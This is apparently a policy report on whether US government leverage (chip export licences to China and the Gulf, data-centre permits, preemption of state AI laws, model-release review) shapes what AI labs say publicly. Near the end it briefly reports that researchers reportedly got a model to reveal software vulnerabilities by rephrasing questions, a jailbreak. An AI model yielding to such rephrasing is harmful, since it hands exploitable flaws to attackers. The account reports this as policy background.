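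Unlike an implicit bargain, these arrangements had public terms, and the government asked for money. A government that earns a share of sales has a reason to approve them whatever the seller says about AI policy. But Trump settled the first percentage in a conversation with one chief executive, which gives other executives a reason to stay on good terms with him.

Nvidia's experience also shows that a company could gain by disagreeing with the administration. Huang lobbied against the H20 restriction, and Trump gave way. But Huang was friendly with the president and was asking for looser rules, so his success is weak evidence of how officials would treat a company asking for stricter ones.

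Tariffs gave the White House another way to treat companies differently. In August 2025 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imported semiconductors, with an exemption for companies that built factories in the US. The 25% duty he imposed in January 2026 was much narrower and exempted chips meant for the American technology supply chain. A lab building data centres in the US therefore avoids the duty without asking for special treatment. Exemptions in return for investment give officials more discretion, since they have to decide which promises qualify, but they mostly affect chipmakers and hardware manufacturers rather than labs.

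### What reached China

US approval did not bring immediate sales. In February 2026 Nvidia had a licence for a small number of H200s but no revenue from them. It restarted production in March after receiving Chinese orders. By May the Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Chinese officials were discouraging purchases. They wanted companies to use domestic chips and, according to Engadget, they also worried that chips routed through the US might contain hidden vulnerabilities.

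Sales came later in the year, and in the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from its Hopper family, which includes the H200. The government's share was $600 million if it collected 25% on all of these sales, but the $2.4 billion may include Hopper chips other than the H200. Financial Express reported that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

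On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments but gave no reason. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Huang had resigned the week before, following scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia also created a board committee on national security and export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Huang returned after 11 days, with help from Trump.

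### Did anyone change their view?

Anthropic welcomed much of the AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025, the month it reversed the H20 restriction, but still called for strict export controls. On 2 December, shortly before Trump's H200 announcement, Anthropic's head of national security told a Senate subcommittee that the administration should resist pressure to export "H200-class chips" to China (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). He argued that relaxing the controls would come to look as foolish as the Clinton administration's decision to admit China to the World Trade Organization.

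Chhabra's testimony avoided blaming Trump. He praised the administration for keeping Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips out of China, criticised the Biden administration for acting too slowly, and described the danger as pressure on the White House. Anthropic became blunter after Trump approved the H200. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling such chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, which suggests the company was not trying to avoid offence.

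This counts against the claim that dependence softens every lab on every subject. But it is weaker evidence of Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices, because the controls it wanted would also have hurt its Chinese competitors and left more chips for American labs. Anthropic gave up some revenue in September 2025, when it barred companies majority-owned by Chinese entities from using Claude anywhere in the world. Chhabra presented this as putting national security ahead of near-term profit. The decision is better evidence of conviction than Anthropic's lobbying, though how much revenue the company lost is unclear.

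OpenAI came closer to changing its view. In March 2025 it asked the government to keep strict controls on China and perhaps extend them. In August, a month after the H20 reversal, chief executive Sam Altman told CNBC that he doubted export controls would be enough to hold China back. "My instinct is that doesn't work," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says that export controls alone won't hold back*. OpenAI was then a partner in Stargate UAE, which needed American chips and had not yet received them.

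The timing fits the hypothesis, but Altman didn't ask the government to lift the controls, and someone can support a policy while doubting that it will succeed. Chinese labs had also made progress that year. A single interview is weak evidence of a change in company policy, especially when compared with a formal submission that other people at OpenAI wrote.

Comparing the two labs gives some support to the idea that dependence matters. OpenAI had more at stake in chip exports to the Gulf and criticized the administration's China policy less than Anthropic, which had no known project there. However, Anthropic's views may explain why it had less at stake. In its March 2025 submission, the company warned that authoritarian governments were offering American AI companies cheap energy, and that moving models to those countries could expose them to theft or coercion. A company that believes this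 is less likely to build in the Gulf. Microsoft doesn't fit the pattern, since it had the most established business in the UAE of any of these companies and still backed the GAIN AI Act.

China policy was also a relatively safe subject for disagreement. Many Republicans in Congress wanted tighter controls, so a lab that opposed the White House on chips had powerful allies in the president's party. The companies that backed the GAIN AI Act also stood to benefit from it. A lab might speak freely about chips and still hold back on safety rules, where it would have less to gain and fewer Republican allies.

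By late 2026 the administration had moved closer to Anthropic's position. Chhabra had asked the administration to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in other countries, and the Commerce Department's November rule was a first step towards that. After Huang's resignation, lawmakers from both parties sped up work on stricter controls, including proposals to let Congress block sales that the administration had approved, according to Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China*.

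On 3 December 2026, the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to include three chip bills in the annual defence package. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If it passes, the president will lose some of his discretion over what Nvidia may sell, though Trump has said he opposes those sales anyway.

Nvidia has changed its public position the most. At a Senate hearing that day, Huang said that the best chips should go to American companies, and Banks asked why Nvidia had fought his bill to guarantee that. Huang replied that he did not know the bill's details. That week Nvidia also said it would require some cloud companies outside the US to use software that can track where its chips are. An industry group that Nvidia belongs to had earlier called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia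 made these concessions after a scandal and under pressure from Congress, while the president was still an ally, so fear of losing a licence from the executive branch does not explain them well.

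## Power, land and permits for data centres

Federal officials have less control over where AI companies build data centres in the US than over chip exports. Cities, counties, states and utilities make most decisions about land and electricity. If needing approvals makes labs hold back criticism of the White House, data centres should have a smaller effect than export licences.

### What a data centre needs before it runs

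A developer usually begins by asking a utility for a grid connection. Engineers study whether the existing lines and substations can carry the extra load, and the study and any upgrades may take years. Meanwhile, the developer seeks zoning approval, water, and permits for construction runoff and backup generators.

Some developers avoid the wait by building their own power plants. The Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counted 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centres, enough to power 65% of American homes. These plants need air permits and a gas supply. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it would bear fuel costs at some planned data centres with on-site gas generation, and cited pipeline risks (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers*, 2026).

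| Approval | Who usually decides | Federal role |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and building | City or county | Little, unless the site is federal |
| Air permit for turbines and generators | State or local environmental agency | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national rules |
| Filling wetlands or streams | Army Corps of Engineers | Direct |
| Connection to the grid | Utility or grid operator | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission |
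| Retail electricity rates | State utility commission | FERC regulates wholesale sales only |
| Use of federal land | Energy, Interior or Defense Department | Direct |

Federal environmental review is a separate step that many projects don't go through. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their own major decisions, such as leasing land or issuing certain permits, and a data centre on private land may not need any such decision.

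### The July 2025 order

President Trump signed his main order on the subject, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It directed agencies to identify or create "categorical exclusions", which exempt routine kinds of project from a full environmental study. It also set a presumption that federal money would not trigger a review if it covered less than half of a project's cost. The order directed the EPA to ease its rules on air, water and contaminated land, and allowed a federal permitting council to put projects on a public timetable for faster review.

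Most of this helps the whole industry. A project qualifies if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, so a large data centre can qualify without an official selecting it.

Two parts of the order leave more room for favouritism. One directed the commerce secretary to start a financial support programme that could include loans, loan guarantees and grants, but set no criteria for choosing among qualifying projects. The other directed the Interior and Energy Departments to offer sites on federal land, after consulting the Commerce Department about which developers should get them. Commerce also licenses chip exports, so a lab that offended its leaders could in principle be hurt through both data-centre support and export licensing.

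The Energy Department chose four sites for data centres in July 2025: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. A site benefits a particular developer and its tenants, unlike faster environmental review, which isn't tied to one developer. The order also told the Defense Department to lease land on military bases competitively, which makes favouritism harder if officials publish the terms and follow them.

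However, a lab can often use private land instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data centre would earn $1.5 billion on a federal site and $1.4 billion on the best private one. The federal site is worth only $100 million more, so criticism that cut the chance of getting it by two percentage points would cost the lab $2 million on average. The same drop in the chance of getting a $2 billion export licence would cost $40 million on average if the lab had no other way to use the chips.

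### Connecting to the grid

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider a national rule for connecting large electricity users to the interstate grid. According to FERC, his proposal covered users of more than 20 megawatts. He asked whether those willing to cut their consumption when the grid was strained should get faster connection studies, perhaps within 60 days, and whether large users should pay the full cost of the upgrades they required.

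FERC did not adopt a national rule. In its *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (FERC, 2026), it pointed to steps it had already taken, including a December 2025 order telling PJM, the largest grid operator, to write clear rules for data centres located beside power plants. On 18 June 2026, it ordered six regional grid operators to justify or revise their own rules within 60 days. In *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, Wilson and Li (2026) explain that this regional approach gives regions more flexibility and makes the orders more likely to survive challenges from states.

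The six operators and their members serve nearly two-thirds of the country's electricity load. The orders cover new users of at least 50 megawatts that connect at high voltage. They encourage studies lasting 60 to 90 days. They also encourage larger financial commitments from applicants, to discourage speculative requests. Wilson and Li expect the orders to shorten waiting times eventually but to have little immediate effect.

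These changes should help every large electricity user in a region, including labs that criticise the White House. The president has influence over FERC because he appoints its commissioners and chooses their chairman. But officials who wanted to punish a lab through the grid would need help from the commission, which bases its decisions on a public record, or from grid operators and utilities, which don't work for the president.

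### The electricity pledge

On 4 March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to build, bring or buy the power their data centres need and to pay for grid upgrades, whether or not they use the electricity. Trump said the companies "need some PR help" because people expect data centres to raise their bills (Boak and Daly, 2026, *Trump says deal on data centers will lower electricity prices*).

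The pledge is non-binding, and it gives the companies it names publicity rather than permits. NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities* reports that states are mostly responsible for enforcing such protections. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a critic who said that signatories were opposing state efforts to hold them to the pledge.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all praised or thanked the administration in the statements collected in the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026). Microsoft's Brad Smith said he appreciated Trump's leadership. Oracle said it was proud to take part. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, promised that the company would pay its own way on energy but did not mention Trump or his administration. xAI's own statement did not mention them either,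 although Gwynne Shotwell, the president of its parent company, SpaceX, told Trump that "we want to be on your team". OpenAI depends more on new construction than Google or Microsoft does, so if dependence produced flattery, one would expect Lightcap's statement to be more flattering than theirs, not less. This is weak evidence, because the White House chose which remarks to publish.

Anthropic did not sign the White House pledge. SiliconANGLE's *Big tech companies sign Trump’s voluntary pledge to protect Americans* (2026) described its absence as unsurprising, given its dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models. That is the outlet's inference, and it is unclear whether the White House invited Anthropic. The company had also made a similar promise three weeks earlier, as Plautz (2026) reported in *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs*. Several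 of its largest suppliers of computing power signed the White House pledge.

In July the White House added 55 utilities, 106 energy cooperatives, 28 data-centre developers and 23 governors, all Republicans. Spokespeople for Democratic governors Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Wes Moore of Maryland told NOTUS that the White House had not invited either governor, although both had joined an earlier agreement. The White House may therefore have chosen governors by party, but that is weak evidence of how federal agencies treat companies' permit applications.

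### What the labs asked for

OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted the government to help them get more electricity. In March 2025, Anthropic proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for AI by 2027. OpenAI went further in a letter to the White House science office on 27 October 2025, which urged the country to add 100 gigawatts of generating capacity a year.

OpenAI's Chris Lehane also used the letter to ask for a 35% tax credit for chip factories to be extended to AI data centres, server makers and manufacturers of grid equipment. That would require an act of Congress, and companies meeting the terms could claim the credit whatever they said about the president. Lehane also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, which would give officials more choice over who benefits.

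Nine days later, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the federal government might provide a "backstop" for financing AI infrastructure. A government guarantee lowers borrowing costs because taxpayers cover the lender's losses if the borrower fails. After a public backlash, Friar wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that using the word had confused her point.

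On 6 November David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI and that if one leading company failed, others would take its place. Altman then wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres. He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the US.

Altman's account is broadly consistent with the October letter, in which OpenAI sought guarantees for manufacturers. But OpenAI also asked in the letter for a tax credit for data centres, so it did want public money to reduce their cost. Trump had already listed guarantees in his July order as one way to support data-centre projects.

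The dispute shows little about whether dependence softens what labs say. Friar corrected herself before Sacks responded, which suggests that public anger mattered more than pressure from officials. She was also withdrawing an apparent request for a subsidy, not a position on safety.

### The Texas pause

A president's support does not guarantee that data centres can connect to a state's grid. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, ordered state regulators to audit data centres seeking to join the state's main grid and to withhold new connections until they finished. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs that grid, had more than 1,800 large projects in its queue, about 90% of them data centres. The projects had requested 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new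 data centers* (2026).

That total is far more than companies will build. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that by September ERCOT had excluded 373 projects, totalling 302 gigawatts, from its first group study. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) estimated that about 300 large data centres could face delays.

Projects with their own power plants could at first avoid the pause (WTOP News, *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed*, 2026). But on 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency, which handles air pollution permits, to stop issuing permits for data centres, so developers could no longer easily avoid the state's restrictions by generating power on site.

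The agency had resumed issuing permits by 16 November. One went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre, according to a Politico report cited in FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. As of 28 November there was no public sign that the state had lifted the pause on grid connections. ERCOT's findings are due on 10 December. Abbott lost the governorship on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who has promised to keep data-centre approvals on hold until legislators pass stricter laws, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

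The audit is also rare evidence of how far companies will cooperate with an official who can refuse them something. Earlier in 2026, Texas regulators asked 377 data-centre firms about their water and power use, and only 28 replied, Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. After Abbott made grid connections depend on the audit, ERCOT received answers for 93% of 465 projects. Companies evidently took the state's questions more seriously when it could keep them off the grid, although the two groups differ and handing over data is not the same as dropping a criticism.

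Governments outside Texas are also slowing construction. Jacobs describes a statewide moratorium in New York, and DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* reports that the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted in September to pause new applications. Labs that build or rent in these places have reason to seek the goodwill of governors and county boards, whose aims may differ from those of the White House.

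### Has a permit depended on what a company said?

No documented case links a federal permit, site or grid decision to an AI company's public position on safety or regulation. Anthropic's absence from the pledge ceremony is the closest example, but companies did not have to sign the pledge to get a permit, and the reason for the absence is unknown.

Officials could still apply pressure quietly, such as by delaying a wetlands permit or passing over a developer for a federal site without explanation. This would be a clumsy way to punish a lab, though, because the applicant is often a developer or cloud company with other customers. Delaying an Amazon data centre to hurt Anthropic would also hurt Amazon and slow the construction that the president has promised to speed up.

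## Federal relief from state AI laws

Officials would find it harder to punish a single critic by withholding relief from state AI laws than by withholding a federal site or an export licence, because federal preemption would free every lab from those laws. The fights over preemption since 2025 therefore test whether labs speak more freely when officials can't withhold a benefit from them alone.

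### What preemption would save companies

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are closely related laws on the safety of the most advanced models. A lab covered by all three has to track several sets of definitions, deadlines and reporting channels. The extra paperwork is a small cost for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, and its larger fear is that the next state will impose different requirements.

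State laws burden AI companies more when they require changes to the product itself. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions on matters such as jobs and healthcare. xAI told a federal court that compliance would mean "redesigning, retraining, or constraining the Grok model", according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*.

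The industry's best-known estimate measures what the federal government would gain from preemption, not what companies would save. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, put that gain at about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions.

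Only Congress can grant most of this relief. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* compares AI with airlines and car emissions, where Congress expressly limited what states could regulate. Without such a statute, a president depends on judges to strike down state laws and can attach conditions to federal money only as far as existing law allows.

### The moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money to comply with Senate budget rules. Many Republicans opposed it, including governors and state attorneys general. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, negotiated a five-year compromise, abandoned it, and then led the effort to remove the moratorium from the bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July.

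Supporters tried again that autumn, this time by attaching preemption to the annual defence bill, but they could not get enough votes. Trump signed his executive order on 11 December.

### What the December 2025 order achieved

The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gave three reasons for overriding state laws: fifty sets of rules would burden companies, especially start-ups; some states were forcing "ideological bias" into models; and some were regulating beyond their borders. It directed several agencies to act, mostly by fixed dates.

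| Step | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March | Missed the deadline |
| Commerce Department notice barring states with such laws from some broadband money | 11 March | Still missing on 30 September |
| FTC statement on when federal law overrides state law | 11 March | Proposed on 1 July |
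| Federal Communications Commission proceeding on a national reporting standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Could not start on schedule without the list |
| Recommendation to Congress for a national law | None | Framework published on 20 March |

Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported the missed March deadlines and noted that agencies had little time to devise new policies that would survive in court. The FTC's proposal used Colorado's AI Act as an example, although the state had already repealed the relevant rules (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

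The broadband money was the administration's clearest means of pressuring states. About $21 billion remained in the programme after states had planned their networks, and the order barred states with "onerous" AI laws from using money for anything other than building networks. Guidance on that money would have to name the barred states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). While Commerce delayed the guidance, every state had to wait, including those with no AI laws. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that six senators, two of them Republicans, urged the department to publish the guidance.

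The order also told agencies to consider making other grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws. Like the broadband condition, this would have pressured states rather than companies. If California had agreed to stop enforcing SB 53, every lab would have benefited.

Axios described White House calls to state legislators as a "whack-a-mole approach" used in place of a national policy. The approach worked at least partly in Utah, where Doug Fiefia's bill on frontier models failed after the White House opposed it. Four months later Fiefia, a Republican, beat a Republican incumbent in a state Senate primary with 69.5% of the vote, so opposing the White House on AI evidently did not turn most Republican primary voters against him. He plans to reintroduce the bill, according to Keith.

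### xAI's lawsuits

Two suits by xAI show how the Justice Department can help a particular company. xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, before the state's AI Act took effect. The company argued that the act forced it to express the state's views through Grok and regulated conduct outside Colorado. Two weeks later the Justice Department asked to join the case, claiming that the act encouraged discrimination based on race, sex and other characteristics. The court allowed the department to join.

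Colorado's legislature acted before the judge ruled. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law based mainly on giving people notice when companies use AI. EPIC, the civil liberties group, complained that it dropped important safety and testing requirements. The suits may have encouraged the change, but they produced no ruling that other states had to follow.

The Justice Department's support for xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law is weak evidence of a favour to Elon Musk, who runs the company. Trump's order had singled out that law four months before xAI sued, so the department was following a stated policy.

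The department's support is harder to explain in Minnesota. On 27 July, xAI sued over the state's ban on technology that creates realistic nude images of identifiable people, five days before the ban took effect. The Justice Department then filed a statement arguing that the law covered lawful conduct that federal law did not prohibit, according to The New Republic's *Trump’s DOJ and Elon Musk Think AI Has a Right to Turn*. The December order had focused on barriers to AI development and did not mention laws of this kind. Still, the department's free speech argument may have been sincere, and there is no similar suit by a lab that had angered the White House to compare with this one.

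Its support did not bring early success in court. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the judge refused to block the law on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue. The judge did not assess whether xAI was likely to win the case, and the company appealed.

xAI had asked the court to stop Minnesota from enforcing the law against xAI alone. Such an order would have been an excludable benefit, because it would have left other companies facing penalties of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department can also decide which companies' lawsuits to support. It therefore has some power to favour one company over another on state law, though a company can sue without its help and a favourable ruling could help rivals in later cases.

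### Bills in Congress

The March 2026 framework was a four-page list of priorities that left Congress to write the law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined federal duties on safety and incident reporting with a three-year limit on state laws.

The draft divided people who wanted federal safety rules. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but thought its broad preemption made it harmful on balance. A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that companies would use the preemption clause to challenge state laws in court.

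In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would have stopped states from adding duties for developers on outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still have regulated businesses that use AI, protected children and set rules for their own purchases, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

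With those exceptions, the bill would probably not have helped xAI against the Colorado or Minnesota law, since both dealt with other kinds of harm. A lab worried about safety audits would have gained more. How much preemption helps a company therefore depends on which state laws it displaces.

The bill would also have given the executive branch new powers over individual labs. The commerce secretary could have suspended a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and a new official would have licensed the organisations that assess the largest developers. A lab might therefore have faced fewer state rules but depended more on the Commerce Department. However, the bill required written reasons for a suspension, a hearing for the developer and a right to appeal to a court, which would have made it harder for officials to hide retaliation.

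After the Democrats' victory in November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which sets a national minimum and lets states go further. Suppose, hypothetically, that federal law requires companies to report an incident within three days, while one state allows ten days and another allows only one. The July bill would leave only the three-day federal rule in force, while Trahan's new version would also keep the one-day state rule. Her version would still free companies from the ten-day rule, but they need that relief least because a report filed within three days already meets the ten-day deadline.

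Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. The current bill will expire when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. In the next Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, short of the 290 and 67 votes needed to override a veto if every member votes. Companies that want a national standard therefore still have a reason to stay on good terms with the president.

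State officials are also resisting. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI development and leave state laws in place, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

### Where the labs stood

The labs wanted different things from this fight.

| Company | Moratorium, 2025 | State laws, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opposed it publicly | Endorsed SB 53; criticised an early version of the RAISE Act, then welcomed the final law |
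| OpenAI | Warned against 50 sets of rules | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements; welcomed the final RAISE Act |
| Google | Its lobbyists reportedly supported it | Belonged to trade groups that opposed SB 53 |
| Meta | Its lobbyists reportedly supported it | Called SB 53 a positive step after it became law |
| xAI | No clear public position | Sued Colorado and Minnesota |

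Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in June 2025 that a ten-year moratorium was too blunt given how quickly the technology was changing. He wanted a federal transparency standard instead. In September Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but said it would prefer national rules.

OpenAI was more cautious. In an August 2025 letter that did not mention SB 53, it urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to treat a company as complying with state rules if it had signed a safety agreement with the federal government or joined the European Union's code of practice. The proposal was close to the White House's preference for national rules, but a company operating in every state would want the same thing even without pressure from officials.

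Both labs welcomed New York's RAISE Act when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, days after Trump's order against state AI laws. They also called for federal legislation. OpenAI was then relying on the administration for chips in the Gulf, so its support suggests that dependence did not make it avoid every position the White House disliked. But Hochul had brought the bill closer to California's law, which made it easier for a lab to accept. Supporting a law that is about to take effect is also less risky than backing a bill that might fail without help.

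It is unclear where each lab stood on Illinois's SB 315 before it passed, or on California's SB 813, a proposal to let private bodies certify AI developers and give certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Neither bill therefore adds much to the comparison.

Companies that want preemption can also let others push for it. The trade group CCIA unsuccessfully asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026. xAI challenged Colorado's AI Act in its own name, and other developers benefited when the state replaced the act. This looks like free riding, although some of them may have had fewer objections to the act than xAI did.

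### Anthropic's opposition and its own draft

The moratorium lost so badly in the Senate that Anthropic's opposition was unlikely to change the result. Under the earlier model, Anthropic therefore had little risk of losing the moratorium's benefits by speaking out, and doing so could win it trust among customers, staff and state legislators.

Anthropic evidently faced no swift, coordinated punishment for opposing the moratorium. Two weeks after the Senate vote, the Defense Department gave it a contract worth up to $200 million, alongside similar contracts for Google, OpenAI and xAI. The company may have suffered politically later, since Sacks publicly criticized it in October, after it had also endorsed SB 53.

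By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was itself offering Congress some preemption of state AI laws. In October, someone leaked a federal AI safety bill that the company had drafted and shared with a few congressional offices. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that the draft put Anthropic on the defensive.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that since 2024 the company had accepted preemption on AI safety only in return for a very strong federal standard. He said preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and promised to make the states' role clearer. The blogger thezvi quoted Cimino's reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and rejected it. He thought the draft was weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act, and that Anthropic had offered too much just as public opinion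 was moving towards stricter rules.

The draft is not a clear reversal, because the 2025 moratorium would have removed state laws without replacing them with federal safety rules. Cimino also said that some members of Congress would not support a bill unless it limited regulation, a reason unrelated to licences or contracts. Anthropic may have made concessions to win votes, though the president would also have had to sign the bill.

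The draft would have required Commerce to get a federal court's permission before blocking a dangerous model, while the FRONTIER Act would have let the commerce secretary act first. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the court requirement because Commerce had restricted two of its models four months earlier. But Cimino said the new process would not replace export controls, which Commerce had used to restrict those models.

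## Government control over the release of models

Frontier labs sell models, so an official who can stop a release has more power over a lab than one who can delay construction. The US government first used that power in June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed an order making government review of new models voluntary.

### Why the White House changed course

The change followed Anthropic's Mythos, a model that finds flaws in software with unusual speed and precision. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave it to selected companies and agencies, so they could repair their own systems first. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos's abilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Officials had not yet restricted any model, but Axios, citing people at top AI companies, reported that the labs were already cooperating with White House plans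 to review new models, partly to avoid "more draconian steps".

Officials disagreed about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* reports that colleagues quickly played down his remark and that he later said nobody wanted a big new bureaucracy to approve AI.

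The White House then drafted an order that would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump postponed the signing in May after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks reportedly objected. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) cites a Politico report that Sacks told Trump he feared voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the order. OpenAI's position was stricter than the president's, but it had little reason to expect punishment for backing a White House draft.

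### The order of 2 June

Trump signed a shorter version on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, agencies had 60 days to design a process with these steps:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking abilities.
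2. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. But he left each agency's existing legal powers intact, so the Commerce Department could still restrict a model under export law.

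Commerce also runs the government's main civilian team for testing AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios reported, citing a source, that officials told CAISI's staff days later to take down the web page about the agreements and gave no reason. Trump's order does not name CAISI. It gives Commerce a consulting role, through the institute that houses CAISI, and leaves the main decision to the National Security Agency.

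### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. The letter covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has more safeguards and was sold to the public, while Mythos 5 went to a smaller group. Anthropic would need a licence before any foreign national could use either one, including those in the US and those it employs.

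Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. It could not screen users by nationality that quickly. Many people reach a model through another company's software, which sends requests automatically, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for every customer.

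Lutnick did not mention cybersecurity in the letter. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had reportedly found that they could get Fable 5 to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and Amazon told the administration. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, but it also sells competing models. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, reports both a charitable reading, that Amazon was sincerely alarmed, and a cynical one, that it did not mind a competitor having a setback.

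Kessler, of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision followed the government's own assessment of the risk, and denied that it rested on a phone call. He pointed to CAISI as the office that assesses models, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that Commerce had not put the decision through the review by other departments that an ordinary export licence gets.

### The legal and technical objections

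Lutnick relied on two powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act, lets the government place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

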